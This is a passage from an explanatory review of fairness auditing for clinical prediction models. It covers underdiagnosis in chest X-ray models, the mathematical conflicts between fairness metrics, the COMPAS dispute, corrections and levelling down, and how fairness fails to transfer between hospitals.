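In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argue that the audit could not show what caused the gaps. They first point to differences in prevalence. Among women over 40 in CheXpert, 7% of White patients and 9% of Black patients had no finding, compared with 15% and 21% among women under 40. A model that learns that young patients are more often healthy will tend to give them higher "no finding" scores, including those who are ill. With one threshold for everyone, it will then miss more disease in young patients even if it recognises the signs equally well at every age.

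Their second objection concerns the labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' reports. The "no finding" labels in CheXpert had an F1 score of only 0.76 when compared with radiologists' own annotations. If radiologists had also missed disease more often in some groups, the labels would repeat those errors. Because the training and test images came from the same collections, an unfair model that reproduced the errors could appear fair, while a fair model that detected the missed disease could appear unfair. Bernhardt and colleagues consider new, unbiased labels the most effective remedy.

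Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had acknowledged that the labels might contain the same bias as clinical care, and that nobody had tested the labelling software by group. They still argued that underdiagnosis rates should be equal whatever the prevalence, because members of a group are worse off if the model misses their disease more often. Differences in prevalence may explain the gap, but patients in the group with more missed diagnoses still wait longer for care.

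### What later studies found

Later studies reproduced the gap and found that it depends heavily on the shared threshold. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022), a model trained on MIMIC-CXR again underdiagnosed Black patients more often than White patients, but the two groups did not differ significantly in AUROC or calibration error. Sutariya and Petersen also found a significant gap in the error rate but not in AUROC, using one image per patient and a test set of 1,757 images with similar numbers from five racial groups.

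Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether this pattern was general, using 117 chest X-ray models that each detected one of 13 findings. Within MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, no model had a significant difference in AUROC between racial groups. But false-positive rates (here, false alarms about disease) differed significantly in 107 models in MIMIC-CXR and 54 in CheXpert. The median gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 images without the finding in MIMIC-CXR, and 6 in CheXpert.

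Groups with fewer false alarms often had more missed disease. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the median false-alarm rate was 13% for Hispanic patients and 28% for White patients, but the models detected only 50% of findings in Hispanic patients, compared with 70% in White patients. A shared threshold produces this pattern when one group's scores are lower overall. The same mechanism is another possible explanation for why the two error rates moved in opposite directions in 2021.

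Differences in age and in how the X-rays were taken could also have produced the gaps. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore compared patients of similar ages, from the same hospital and with the same X-ray view. Race gaps in false-positive rates remained significant in 88 of the 117 models. When the researchers combined the hospitals' data, 40 models had a significant race difference in AUROC, although none did within either hospital. The hospitals had different proportions of each racial group, so a difference between hospitals can look like a difference between races. An auditor with data from several hospitals should therefore report results for each hospital separately.

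The AUROC results don't prove that the models rank every racial group equally well. In MIMIC-CXR the median difference was 0.060, but a typical test required a difference of about 0.082 for significance, even before correction for multiple tests. AUROC also differed significantly between age groups in 64 of the 117 models, so the choice of threshold can't explain every gap. None of these studies resolves the objection about labels, because they used the same collections and largely the same labels.

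The problem also occurs in a newer kind of model that learns from images and text together. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that one such model's underdiagnosis rate in MIMIC-CXR differed by around 20% between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

### Software for computing the metrics

AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn are open-source toolkits that calculate common group metrics. Sutariya and Petersen, who developed meval, point out that the other two lack many standard performance metrics, significance tests and separate calibration curves for each group. Meval needs only a table of predictions, labels and patient characteristics, so a hospital can use it without access to the model. It calculates uncertainty intervals, corrects for multiple tests and produces a report on intersectional groups. By default, it compares each group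 with patients who differ on every attribute that defines the group. Women under 25, for example, are compared only with men aged 25 and over, so an auditor must run separate tests to compare them with men under 25 or women aged 25 and over.

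## Why fairness metrics conflict, and how to choose among them

The model in the two-group example has the same true-positive and false-positive rates in both groups, but 67% of its flags are correct in group A and 47% in group B. This conflict is mathematical, because when an illness is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect model will almost always fail at least one of the common fairness metrics. An auditor therefore needs a reason to prefer one metric over another.

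### The arithmetic behind the conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how prevalence links the rates. Take a group with prevalence *p*, true-positive rate TPR, false-positive rate FPR and positive predictive value PPV. The model correctly flags a share TPR × *p* of the whole group and wrongly flags a share FPR × (1 − *p*). For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so

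FPR × (1 − *p*) = TPR × *p* × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing both sides by 1 − *p* gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For group A, the false-positive rate is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 10%. If two groups have the same true-positive rate and positive predictive value, only the first factor can differ, so their false-positive rates are equal only if their prevalences are equal or the model makes no false positives.

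In group B, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 0.11 instead of 0.25. To match group A's positive predictive value while still finding 80 ill patients, the model could make only 40 false positives in group B instead of 90. Group B's false-positive rate would then be 4.4%, against 10% in group A, so the model would satisfy predictive parity but not equalised odds. Raising group B's threshold would remove some false positives but also miss more ill patients, so the developers would need a model that better distinguishes ill patients from well ones in group B. They could also reach predictive parity by making the model worse for group A. With 180 false positives instead of 80, group A's positive predictive value would fall to 47%, the same as group B's, and 100 more well patients would have an unnecessary intervention.

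Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel theorem for predicted risks, which shows that the conflict doesn't come from using a threshold. They set three conditions: the model is calibrated in each group, ill patients have the same average predicted risk in both groups, and so do well patients. Call the average *a* for ill patients and *b* for well ones. In a calibrated group the average predicted risk equals the prevalence, so

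*p* = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

which rearranges to

*p*/(1 − *p*) = *b*/(1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their prevalences must be equal unless *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, which makes the fraction undefined. In that case, the model gives every ill patient a risk of 100% and every well patient a risk of 0%. Equal prevalence and perfect prediction are therefore the only exceptions, and clinical models rarely meet either condition.

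Demographic parity conflicts with the other metrics too. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that when prevalence differs between groups, an informative but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of three conditions: the same distribution of scores in both groups, the same distribution of scores among people with the same outcome, and the same probability of the outcome at a given score. The paper also proves that passing a finite list of criteria never certifies fairness, because if the groups' data differ at all, some further comparison will reveal a gap. That comparison may be one that no clinician cares about, such as a difference in average age, so the theorem is a weak reason to keep adding metrics.

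### The COMPAS dispute

Researchers studying educational and employment tests found similar conflicts in the 1960s and 1970s. The modern debate began in 2016 with COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, compared the tool's scores with what defendants in one Florida county did over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

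In its *Response to ProPublica*, the developer, Northpointe, rejected the charge of racial bias, arguing that the tool satisfied predictive parity. ProPublica's own figures support this, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants predicted to reoffend did so. Chouldechova's identity reconciles the two positions. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. This difference would make the false-positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants even if the true-positive rates and positive predictive values were equal.

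*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that an error in building the dataset raised the measured overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error changed the predictive values but had little effect on the false-positive and false-negative rates. Medical test sets can have the same problem if researchers add ill patients to get enough cases. If group B had 200 ill patients instead of 100, and the same 900 well ones, the positive predictive value would rise from 47% to 64% without any change to the model.

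Chouldechova also examined who is harmed by unequal errors. If a high score brings a harsher penalty, then among people who would not have reoffended, those in the group with the higher false-positive rate receive harsher penalties on average. In medicine, a high score more often brings help, and the people harmed are then those the model misses.

### Meeting several metrics approximately

The theorems concern exact equality, which few auditors require. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of rates that satisfy Chouldechova's identity when false-positive rates, false-negative rates and positive predictive values may each differ between two groups by up to five percentage points. They found many when the groups' prevalences were less than 20 points apart, especially when both were near 50%.

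In the two-group example, a tolerance of five points means that group B's false positives must fall from 90 to 49 instead of 40, which is still a cut of almost half. A tolerance in percentage points is also lenient when rates are low. Group B's false-positive rate would be 5.4%, and a well patient in group A would still be nearly twice as likely to have a needless intervention as one in group B.

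Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets for sets of people whom a model could flag without breaking the limits. In a Bangladeshi diabetes dataset, where 90% of women and 45% of men had the disease, they found such sets only when the model flagged 5% to 10% of people. For one school exam in Ukraine, where the prevalences were 4% and 11%, they found none. Their program used everyone's actual outcome to choose whom to flag, so finding a set doesn't show that a model could identify the same people from their records.

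Other researchers adjust a finished model. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder, 2022) describes a method that keeps violations of demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity small at the same time, with little loss of performance in experiments. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) cites work that reconciles calibration with equal error rates by requiring the predicted risks to be calibrated and the flags to have equal error rates between groups. This is consistent with Chouldechova's identity, because the flags' positive predictive values can still differ between groups.

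A more accurate model also reduces the conflict. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, prove that if a model is calibrated for the population as a whole,

imbalance + miscalibration = MSE × [P(group A | ill) − P(group A | well)]

Imbalance is a weighted sum of the groups' differences in average predicted risk among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is a weighted sum of the groups' differences in observed risk among people with the same predicted risk. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, which is coded as 1 or 0. In the two-group example, 67% of ill patients and 47% of well patients belong to group A, so the bracket is about 0.20 for any model. A correction that leaves the MSE unchanged can only trade one kind of unfairness for the other, while halving the MSE halves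 the total. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel in the total, so a low total doesn't rule out a serious gap at one level of risk.

### Different error rates under one threshold

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue, more fundamentally, that unequal error rates are often not evidence of unfairness, because they arise even when a decision-maker knows everyone's true risk and applies the same sound threshold to all. In an invented example of this, each group has 1,000 patients, every patient has a true risk of either 5% or 40%, and the model flags those above 15%.

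| | Group G | Group H |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 5% risk, not flagged | 800 | 500 |
| Patients with a 40% risk, flagged | 200 | 500 |
| Ill patients | 40 + 80 = 120 | 25 + 200 = 225 |
| True-positive rate | 80/120 = 67% | 200/225 = 89% |
| False-positive rate | 120/880 = 14% | 300/775 = 39% |
| Positive predictive value | 80/200 = 40% | 200/500 = 40% |

Patients with the same risk get the same treatment in both groups, but the groups' true-positive rates differ by 22 points. The true-positive rate is calculated over all of a group's ill patients and the false-positive rate over all its well patients, so both rates depend on how many patients have risks far above or below the threshold. Economists call this dependence infra-marginality. To raise group G's true-positive rate to 89%, the hospital would have to flag about 530 patients with a 5% risk to find 27 more who are ill. That would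 mean 19 needless interventions for each useful one.

Corbett-Davies and Goel applied the argument to COMPAS data, assuming that a 25% risk of violent reoffending was the right threshold for detention. Equalising false-positive rates would then require a threshold of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper gives these two figures the other way round, but it also says that white defendants would face the stricter threshold, which fits only the order given here.) A developer could also equalise the rates by discarding information about Black defendants until their scores were barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.57.

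The argument depends on the true risks, which no auditor knows. Suppose some of group G's 800 low-risk patients have serious symptoms that nobody recorded. The model gives all 800 the average risk of 5%, and 5% of them turn out to be ill, so the predictions are calibrated. A model with data on those symptoms would have flagged some of these patients. Corbett-Davies and Goel make the same point about a bank that judges applicants only by neighbourhood. Its scores can be calibrated for every racial group while it refuses loans to creditworthy people in poor areas. An auditor who finds unequal error rates and good calibration therefore still has to check whether the model's data were equally informative about both groups.

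### Finding out what explains a gap

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) found that even ideal models trained on representative data generally perform differently across groups. Which metrics differ depends on why the groups' data differ.

In covariate shift, the same risk factors carry the same risk for everyone but are more common in one group. An ideal model is then calibrated in both groups, but its error rates usually differ, as in groups G and H. In label shift, the disease is more common in one group but looks the same in everyone who has it. A model that doesn't use group membership then has equal error rates but underestimates risk in the higher-prevalence group. If the model can infer group membership from its other inputs, as X-ray models can infer race, it behaves much as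 if group membership were an input, and its error rates can also differ.

Pfohl and colleagues recommend that auditors state which causes they assume and add a controlled comparison. The auditor chooses a variable that might explain the gap, such as the predicted risk. The auditor then weights the whole test population so that its mix of predicted risks matches one group's, and compares the weighted result with that group's own. Weighting all 2,000 patients in the table to group H's mix gives a true-positive rate of 89%, the same as group H's, so the mix of risks explains the gap.

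Under covariate shift, any model that ignores group membership passes this comparison when the auditor controls for the risk factors, even if it predicts badly. The comparison can also mislead if a patient's chance of being in the dataset depends on both illness and group. Adding more patients wouldn't solve that problem, because the auditor has to know how patients were selected.

### A decision diagram for clinical models

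Matos and colleagues give the most detailed guidance on choosing metrics for medicine. They screened 820 records and included 42 studies, which described 63 fairness metrics. Only 19 of the metrics were designed for health care, and only one, subgroup net benefit, measures clinical utility, meaning whether acting on the model does more good than harm. Of all the metrics, 48 compare predictions with labels and 33 depend on a threshold.

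Their decision diagram has three steps. The auditor first decides whether the labels, and the patterns of care behind them, are an acceptable standard. If not, the auditor should use a metric that doesn't need labels, such as demographic parity. The auditor then chooses whether to evaluate predicted risks or flags. Predicted risks are more suitable when doctors weigh the number themselves or when hospitals use different thresholds, and flags are more suitable when crossing one threshold triggers an action. If the labels are acceptable, the last step is to choose which aspect of performance to measure. For predicted risks, this can be ranking, calibration or overall accuracy. For flags, it can be one type of error, a summary of all errors, or clinical utility.

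Matos and colleagues also judged the individual metrics. Several headings in their published tables read "performance-independent" where the definitions mean the opposite, so the summary below follows the definitions.

| What the auditor compares across groups | Verdict | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Recommended | Only with a calibration metric, because AUROC measures ranking alone |
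| Calibration | Use with caution | Show a plot for each group and add a measure of ranking |
| Selection rates among patients with the same medical factor | Recommended | If the factor and the sensitive attribute are not expected to interact |
| Overall selection rates | Use with caution | If the groups don't differ in risk and the threshold is appropriate |
| True-positive and false-positive rates | Use with caution | Report both |
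| Positive and negative predictive values | Use with caution | Report both |
| Equalised odds | Inadvisable | It is unclear how to combine two kinds of error in one figure |
| F1 score or overall accuracy | Inadvisable | A flawed model can score higher than a correct one |
| Subgroup net benefit | Recommended | If there is a clear clinical reason for the threshold |

Most published audits don't follow this advice. *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (2024), a review, found 184 uses of group metrics that compared performance, such as accuracy or true-positive rates, but studies rarely considered calibration (n = 9). *Unmasking Bias in AI* (2023), which reviewed models based on health records, found 12 studies that used fairness metrics, of which nine compared error rates and one checked calibration.

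### Two cases

The first example is the care-management programme whose algorithm predicted cost. Cost was not an acceptable standard, so the diagram leads to a metric that doesn't use labels. Because the hospital selected patients using cut-offs, the metric should compare how often the model flags patients in each group. Overall selection rates made the algorithm look favourable to Black patients, so it is more useful to compare rates among equally ill patients, such as Black and White patients with four chronic conditions. The algorithm would probably have failed this test, because Black patients cost less than equally ill White patients.

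A label-free metric can expose the problem, but replacing the label is the better remedy. Once the model predicts illness and clinicians accept that outcome as the right target, the auditor can go through the diagram again. Flagged patients now receive help and places are limited, so the main concern is ill patients who aren't flagged. Bell and colleagues likewise suggest comparing false-negative rates when a programme assists people, which is equivalent to comparing true-positive rates. The auditor should also compare false-positive rates, because each place given to someone who doesn't need it is unavailable to someone who does. Calibration near the cut-off shows whether patients with the same score have the same need.

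The second case, which Matos and colleagues also use, is a model that helps decide which men should have a prostate biopsy. Doctors may refer men whose level of PSA, a protein in the blood, is 3 ng/mL or higher, but only a small proportion have high-grade cancer. The biopsy result is a reliable label, so metrics that use labels are justified. Because doctor and patient can discuss the predicted risk, the auditor should first check calibration, along with AUROC. If the clinic also recommends a biopsy above a set threshold, the auditor should report true-positive and false-positive rates for each group, because missed cancers and needless biopsies both harm patients.

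Because the label depends on a biopsy, it misses cancers in men who never had one, and one group may get fewer follow-up tests. Matos and colleagues therefore suggest also comparing selection rates between groups, after accounting for known risk factors. Any remaining difference may indicate an overlooked risk factor or a problem with how patients entered the dataset.

In both cases the auditor should choose the main metric and the largest acceptable gap before seeing the results. When prevalence differs, someone who chooses the metric afterwards can often find one that the model passes and another that it fails, as ProPublica and Northpointe did with the same data.

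### Where the verdicts are open to dispute

The verdicts are qualitative judgements, and Matos and colleagues call for simulations and studies of real data to test them. They also apply their standard of evidence unevenly. They advise against several variants of AUROC because too little research supports them, but recommend subgroup net benefit, which they acknowledge needs further evaluation. They recommend it because it reflects the quality of decisions, which is a sensible priority but doesn't show how the metric behaves in small groups.

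The advice against equalised odds will meet the most resistance. Elzayn and Goldin describe the principle behind equalised odds as horizontal equity, meaning that people who are alike in the outcome that matters should be treated alike, whatever their group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues defended equal underdiagnosis rates on similar grounds. Matos and colleagues object mainly to merging the two error rates in one figure, so an auditor who reports them separately can respect both positions. They also object that thresholds are often arbitrary, but this objection is weaker when a guideline or the number of available places sets the threshold.

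Corbett-Davies and Goel expect AUROC to differ between groups because, like the error rates, it depends on how risk is distributed, but they call it a reasonable if imperfect measure of predictive performance. AUROC is 0.77 in group G and 0.75 in group H, a much smaller gap than in the error rates, which supports the preference for AUROC, at least in this example. Pfohl and colleagues would want to know why the groups differ before treating a gap in any of these metrics as a fault in the model.

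## Measuring fairness during training and after a correction

Developers usually train many versions of a model and keep one, so a fairness metric they compute during training can affect which version reaches patients. If that version still has a gap, they can try to correct it and measure the effect. But each time they act on a measured gap, the measurement becomes a less reliable indicator of how the model will treat new patients.

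### Group results at each checkpoint

Developers split their records into training, validation and test data. The model learns from the training data, and the developers compare versions of it on the validation data. They should use the test data only once, at the end. During training, they save copies of the model, called checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they can calculate every group's AUROC, calibration and error rates on the validation data, because the overall AUROC can keep rising after a small group's results have started to fall.

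Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, used the AUROC of the worst-performing group to decide when to stop training. They calculated it every 1,000 steps and stopped once it had failed to improve five times in a row. This rule protects the worst-performing group but doesn't limit the gap between groups.

The rule for choosing which version of a model to keep can also undo a correction. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* penalised models for unequal error rates, with penalties of different strengths, and then kept the version with the highest worst-group AUROC. That rule favoured weak penalties, so the chosen models still had unequal error rates.

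### Comparing equally accurate candidates

Models with the same accuracy can have very different gaps in error rates between groups. *FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) trained seven types of model to predict strokes within two years among people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It used records from All of Us and compared groups defined by both race and gender. The equalised odds difference is usually the gap between the highest and lowest groups in true-positive rate or in false-positive rate, whichever gap is larger.

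| Model, before any correction | AUROC | Equalised odds difference |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.826 | 0.360 |
| XGBoost | 0.824 | 0.500 |
| Random forest | 0.824 | 0.063 |
| Support vector machine | 0.798 | 0.174 |
| Decision tree | 0.653 | 1.000 |

Switching from XGBoost to a random forest would apparently have cut the difference from 50 points to 6 with no loss of AUROC. The figures have no uncertainty intervals, though, and the difference of 1 is hard to believe, because it means a rate of 0% in one group and 100% in another in a test set with about 350 strokes. A model that found few strokes in any group would also have a small difference, so a developer would need each group's rates before switching.

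Plotting AUROC against the fairness gap helps when comparing many candidate models. The models that no other model beats on both measures form the Pareto front, and a sensible choice lies on it. Yang and colleagues drew this plot for models that detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. The share of cases that ordinary models missed differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Some corrected models nearly closed this gap at a similar AUROC.

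A plot with two axes shows only two measures. Among the same researchers' models for "no finding", those with smaller gaps in error rates between age groups had larger gaps in calibration error (correlation −0.85) and lower F1 scores.

### Why the final gap needs untouched patients

Suppose developers train 20 candidate models, and each one truly misses five more of every hundred ill patients in group B than in group A. With as many ill patients as in the two-group example, each measured gap has a standard error of about five points, so each candidate has roughly a one-in-ten chance of a measured gap below one point. If the errors were independent, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of the 20 had a gap that small. The developers would choose that candidate and report almost no gap, although it would still miss five more of every hundred ill patients in group B than in group A.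 Candidates tested on the same patients share part of their error, so the actual chance is lower than 87%, but the chosen candidate's measured gap will still tend to be too small.

*Gender bias in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* trained a corrected model from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the best combination of performance and fairness. To find out how much of that version's advantage was luck, developers have to test it on patients whose data played no part in the selection. If they adjust the model after a disappointing result and test it again on the same patients, the test data have become validation data, and they need new patients for the final test.

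A correction can also fail on new patients without any such selection. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) penalised a hospital readmission model for giving different predicted risks to men and women who were later readmitted. On patients held out from training, their measure of this difference rose from 0.0056 without the penalty to 0.0069 with the strongest penalty.

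### Three points at which developers can intervene

Before training, developers can reweight the data so that rare combinations of group and outcome count for more. During training, they can add a penalty, so that the model minimises

prediction error + λ × unfairness

where λ sets how much the penalty matters. They can also train an adversary, a second model that tries to guess a patient's group from the predicted risk and the true outcome. The main model learns to make that guess harder. After training, they can set a different decision threshold for each group.

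The measurements an auditor has to repeat depend on where the correction was made. New thresholds change only which patients are flagged, so the auditor doesn't need to recalculate AUROC or calibration. The other corrections produce a different model, so the auditor has to repeat every measurement.

### A correction measured on cardiovascular risk

In *Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk*, Pfohl, Marafino and colleagues (2019) used an adversary to pursue equalised odds. Their data covered 253,547 Stanford patients aged 40 or over, of whom 5,886 later had a cardiovascular event such as a heart attack or stroke. They trained an ordinary model and three corrected ones, one each for sex, race and age, and tested all four on a tenth of the patients.

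The main measure was the earth mover's distance, the average amount by which one group's predicted risks would have to shift to match the other group's distribution. Among patients who had an event, the correction cut the distance between the sexes from 0.0167 to 0.00593, or from 1.7 percentage points of risk to 0.6. Among patients who did not, it fell from 0.00875 to 0.0026. The error rates below are based on a risk threshold of 7.5%, which guidelines use for prescribing statins.

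| | Ordinary model | Corrected for sex |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all patients | 0.793 | 0.779 |
| AUROC, women | 0.800 | 0.786 |
| AUROC, men | 0.775 | 0.769 |
| Events missed, women | 68.4% | 62.5% |
| Events missed, men | 59.2% | 64.0% |
| False-positive rate, women | 4.2% | 5.7% |
| False-positive rate, men | 8.2% | 6.7% |
| Brier score, all patients | 0.0205 | 0.0206 |

The gap in missed events between women and men shrank from 9.2 points to 1.5. About half of the reduction came from finding more events among women, and the rest came from missing more among men. The model also ranked patients slightly less accurately within each sex.

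The paper measures calibration with the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted risks. The score hardly changed, but that is weak evidence that the model stayed calibrated. Events were so rare that predicting the average risk for every patient would have scored about 0.0227, which leaves little room for the score to change. Events were also more common among men (2.9%) than women (1.9%), so by the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, an imperfect model can't reduce the distance to zero and stay calibrated for both groups. Separate calibration plots for men and women would have shown how much calibration worsened.

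Another version of the study, by Pfohl, Coulet and colleagues (2018), has the same title but a revised cohort. In that version, correcting for sex lowered AUROC from 0.773 to 0.743 but improved the Brier score from 0.0143 to 0.0138. The text describes the result as a loss of calibration in one paragraph and a gain in the next. Predicting the average risk for everyone would have given a Brier score of about 0.0133, better than either model's, so the apparent gain may only mean that the predictions moved closer to the average.

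In the 2019 version, the correction for age did the most harm. The share of missed events fell from 95% to 82% among patients aged 40 to 55 but rose from 35% to 61% among those over 75, who had the most events. The gap between the best- and worst-served age groups narrowed from 60 percentage points to 21. If the test patients had the same mix of ages and event rates as the whole cohort, the corrected model missed about 35 more events than the ordinary one and raised about 190 more false alarms. The correction for race barely worked, and the distance among patients who had an event rose slightly.

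### Levelling down

Levelling down means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off, sometimes along with everyone else. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) gives the simplest method, replacing some of a model's predictions with coin tosses. Suppose a model flags 90% of ill patients in one group and 70% in another. If coin tosses replace half of its predictions, the rates fall to 70% and 60%. The gap halves, but more ill patients are missed in both groups.

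Real corrections can have a similar effect. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, three methods for equalising error rates brought the gaps to zero once the penalty was strong enough, but by then AUROC had dropped sharply and calibration error had risen. No penalty strength improved a group's true-positive rate without lowering its specificity. Methods designed to help the worst-served group did no better than balancing the groups in the training data. In their 2020 study of readmissions, deaths and long hospital stays, Pfohl and colleagues also found that penalties for unequal predictions almost always worsened performance within groups, across 25 combinations of database, outcome and sensitive attribute.

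These results seem to conflict with those from the X-ray models that closed an age gap at a similar AUROC. This may be partly because Yang and colleagues compared one error rate at one threshold, which is easier to equalise than the whole distribution of predicted risks.

A report that gives only accuracy and the number of fairness metrics passed can hide a large drop in the share of true cases a model detects. *FAIR-CARE* (Criscuolo, Salnitri and Martinenghi, 2026) tested 12 corrections on seven health datasets, using 11 fairness metrics. For a decision tree trained on heart attack data, one method of altering the training data raised the number of metrics passed to nine, but the true-positive rate fell from 96% to 36%. Accuracy fell only from 99% to 95% because few patients had the outcome.

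Ratios have the same weakness. *Build fair machine learning models to predict adverse outcomes*, published in July 2026, reports that a heart-failure model missed a smaller share of Black patients than White patients, with a ratio of 0.78 between the two rates. After a correction, the ratio was 0.87. It could have risen because the model missed fewer White patients or because it missed more Black patients, and readers need the separate rates to tell which.

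An auditor can detect levelling down with a table like the one for men and women above, showing each group's true-positive and false-positive rates before and after the correction, with uncertainty intervals. Both rates matter because lowering the threshold always finds at least as many ill patients but also causes more false alarms. Each group's AUROC helps to show whether the model improved or only the threshold changed.

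*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that levelling down is a product of mathematical convenience, and that the only ethically and legally satisfactory approach is to improve results for the worse-off group. For medical imaging, *OxEnsemble* (2025) proposes setting a minimum performance for the worst-served group instead of demanding equal rates. Matos and colleagues note that some researchers who expect performance to vary naturally between groups take the same position. A minimum would have ruled out the coin tosses if it had been set above 60%. It would not by itself stop a developer from worsening results for the better-served group, so the auditor still needs both groups' results.

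### Correcting one attribute can worsen another

A correction for sex can move patients across the threshold in ways that widen a gap by age or race. *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (2023) found that methods targeting one attribute reduced fairness on an ignored attribute in 57.5% of scenarios on average, and in 88.3% for the worst method. Most of the data was unrelated to health, but in two datasets on medical spending, the share of scenarios where fairness fell ranged from 48.5% to 74.2%.

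Correcting for one attribute doesn't always make a model less fair on others. In *Evaluating and mitigating unfairness in multimodal remote mental health assessments*, adjusting thresholds for one attribute improved equalised odds for all the attributes, although F1 scores fell by an average of 0.06. Because the effect on other attributes varies, an auditor has to re-measure every attribute on the original list, including the intersectional groups.

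Souligne and colleagues did this for combinations of race and gender. Their toolkit has 12 corrections, which they applied separately and together. They tested the corrections first on synthetic datasets, each with a built-in bias that a particular correction was meant to remove, and then on the stroke models.

| | Average change in equalised odds difference | Average change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
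| Synthetic data, one correction | −0.018 | −0.001 |
| Synthetic data, several corrections | −0.033 | −0.013 |
| Stroke prediction, one correction | +0.072 | −0.011 |
| Stroke prediction, several corrections | +0.163 | −0.048 |

On the stroke data, only 22% of single corrections and 26% of combinations reduced the gap at all. The contrast with the synthetic data suggests that these methods can work when developers know the cause of a gap, but they rarely know this with real records.

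Reweighting the data and training on balanced samples cut the random forest's difference from 0.063 to 0.014, while AUROC fell from 0.824 to 0.813. This was one of the best results among many, so it needs confirmation on new patients. The best-corrected decision trees still had a difference of at least 0.308, about five times that of the random forest before any correction. Switching from a decision tree to a random forest would therefore have reduced the difference more than correcting the decision tree did.

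### When fairness doesn't transfer to another hospital

The stroke models also faced a harder test than most. Their developers trained them on patients from six US states in 2018 and 2019, then tested them on patients from five other states in 2020 and 2021. Between the two groups, the share of Black patients rose from 9% to 28% and the stroke rate from 7% to 15%. Some corrections may have failed because they were unsuitable, and others because they fitted the training population too closely, but the published averages don't distinguish between these causes.

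The best-known evidence on transfer is a 2024 X-ray study by Yang and colleagues, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on images from one Boston hospital, covering four diagnostic tasks, four sensitive attributes (one of them sex and race combined) and six training methods. They then tested the models on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

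Models with a higher AUROC in Boston generally had a higher AUROC elsewhere, but their fairness elsewhere was much less predictable. In 5 of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in 3 more the relationship was positive but weak. For fluid around the lungs, the correlation between age gaps in Boston and age gaps elsewhere was 0.98. For a collapsed lung, with groups defined by sex and race, the correlation was −0.50.

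A gap can open because a move to another hospital affects one group more than another:

new gap = old gap + change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate

One "no finding" model from Stanford missed disease almost equally often in women and men. On the Boston images, its rate of missed disease rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. Reporting only the gap would not show that the model did worse for both sexes.

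Developers often can't get data from the hospitals that will use their model, so Yang and colleagues looked for a better way to choose a model using only the original data. On average across 42 settings, fairness gaps elsewhere were smaller when they chose the model whose internal representation of an image contained the least information about the patient's group than when they chose the model with the smallest gap on the original data. This is an average result for X-rays, and the chosen model still needs a local test.

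Later work has studied the problem beyond images. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* (2025) used Stanford and Veterans Health Administration records to study models that predict prolonged opioid use. It concludes that differences between populations can distort decision thresholds and give some groups less benefit than others, even when the usual performance metrics don't show it. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2024), Ktena, Wiles and colleagues added synthetic images of under-represented groups and conditions to the training data, which improved fairness on data unlike the original.

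A hospital that buys a model should treat the developer's fairness results as evidence about the developer's patients, not necessarily its own. Before clinicians see any predictions, the hospital can run the model on its own recent records, check the labels, and calculate each group's error rates and calibration at the threshold it plans to use. If a group has too few ill patients for a useful estimate, the hospital may need to pool results with similar hospitals.

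## Testing language models and clinical agents for bias

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, generates text instead of a single predicted risk. Hospitals have begun trying these models for drafting notes, sorting emergency patients by urgency and supporting treatment decisions. Auditors mostly check them for bias with a counterfactual prompt test, in which they give the model the same case twice with only a demographic detail changed and compare the answers.

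### Why the usual metrics fit poorly

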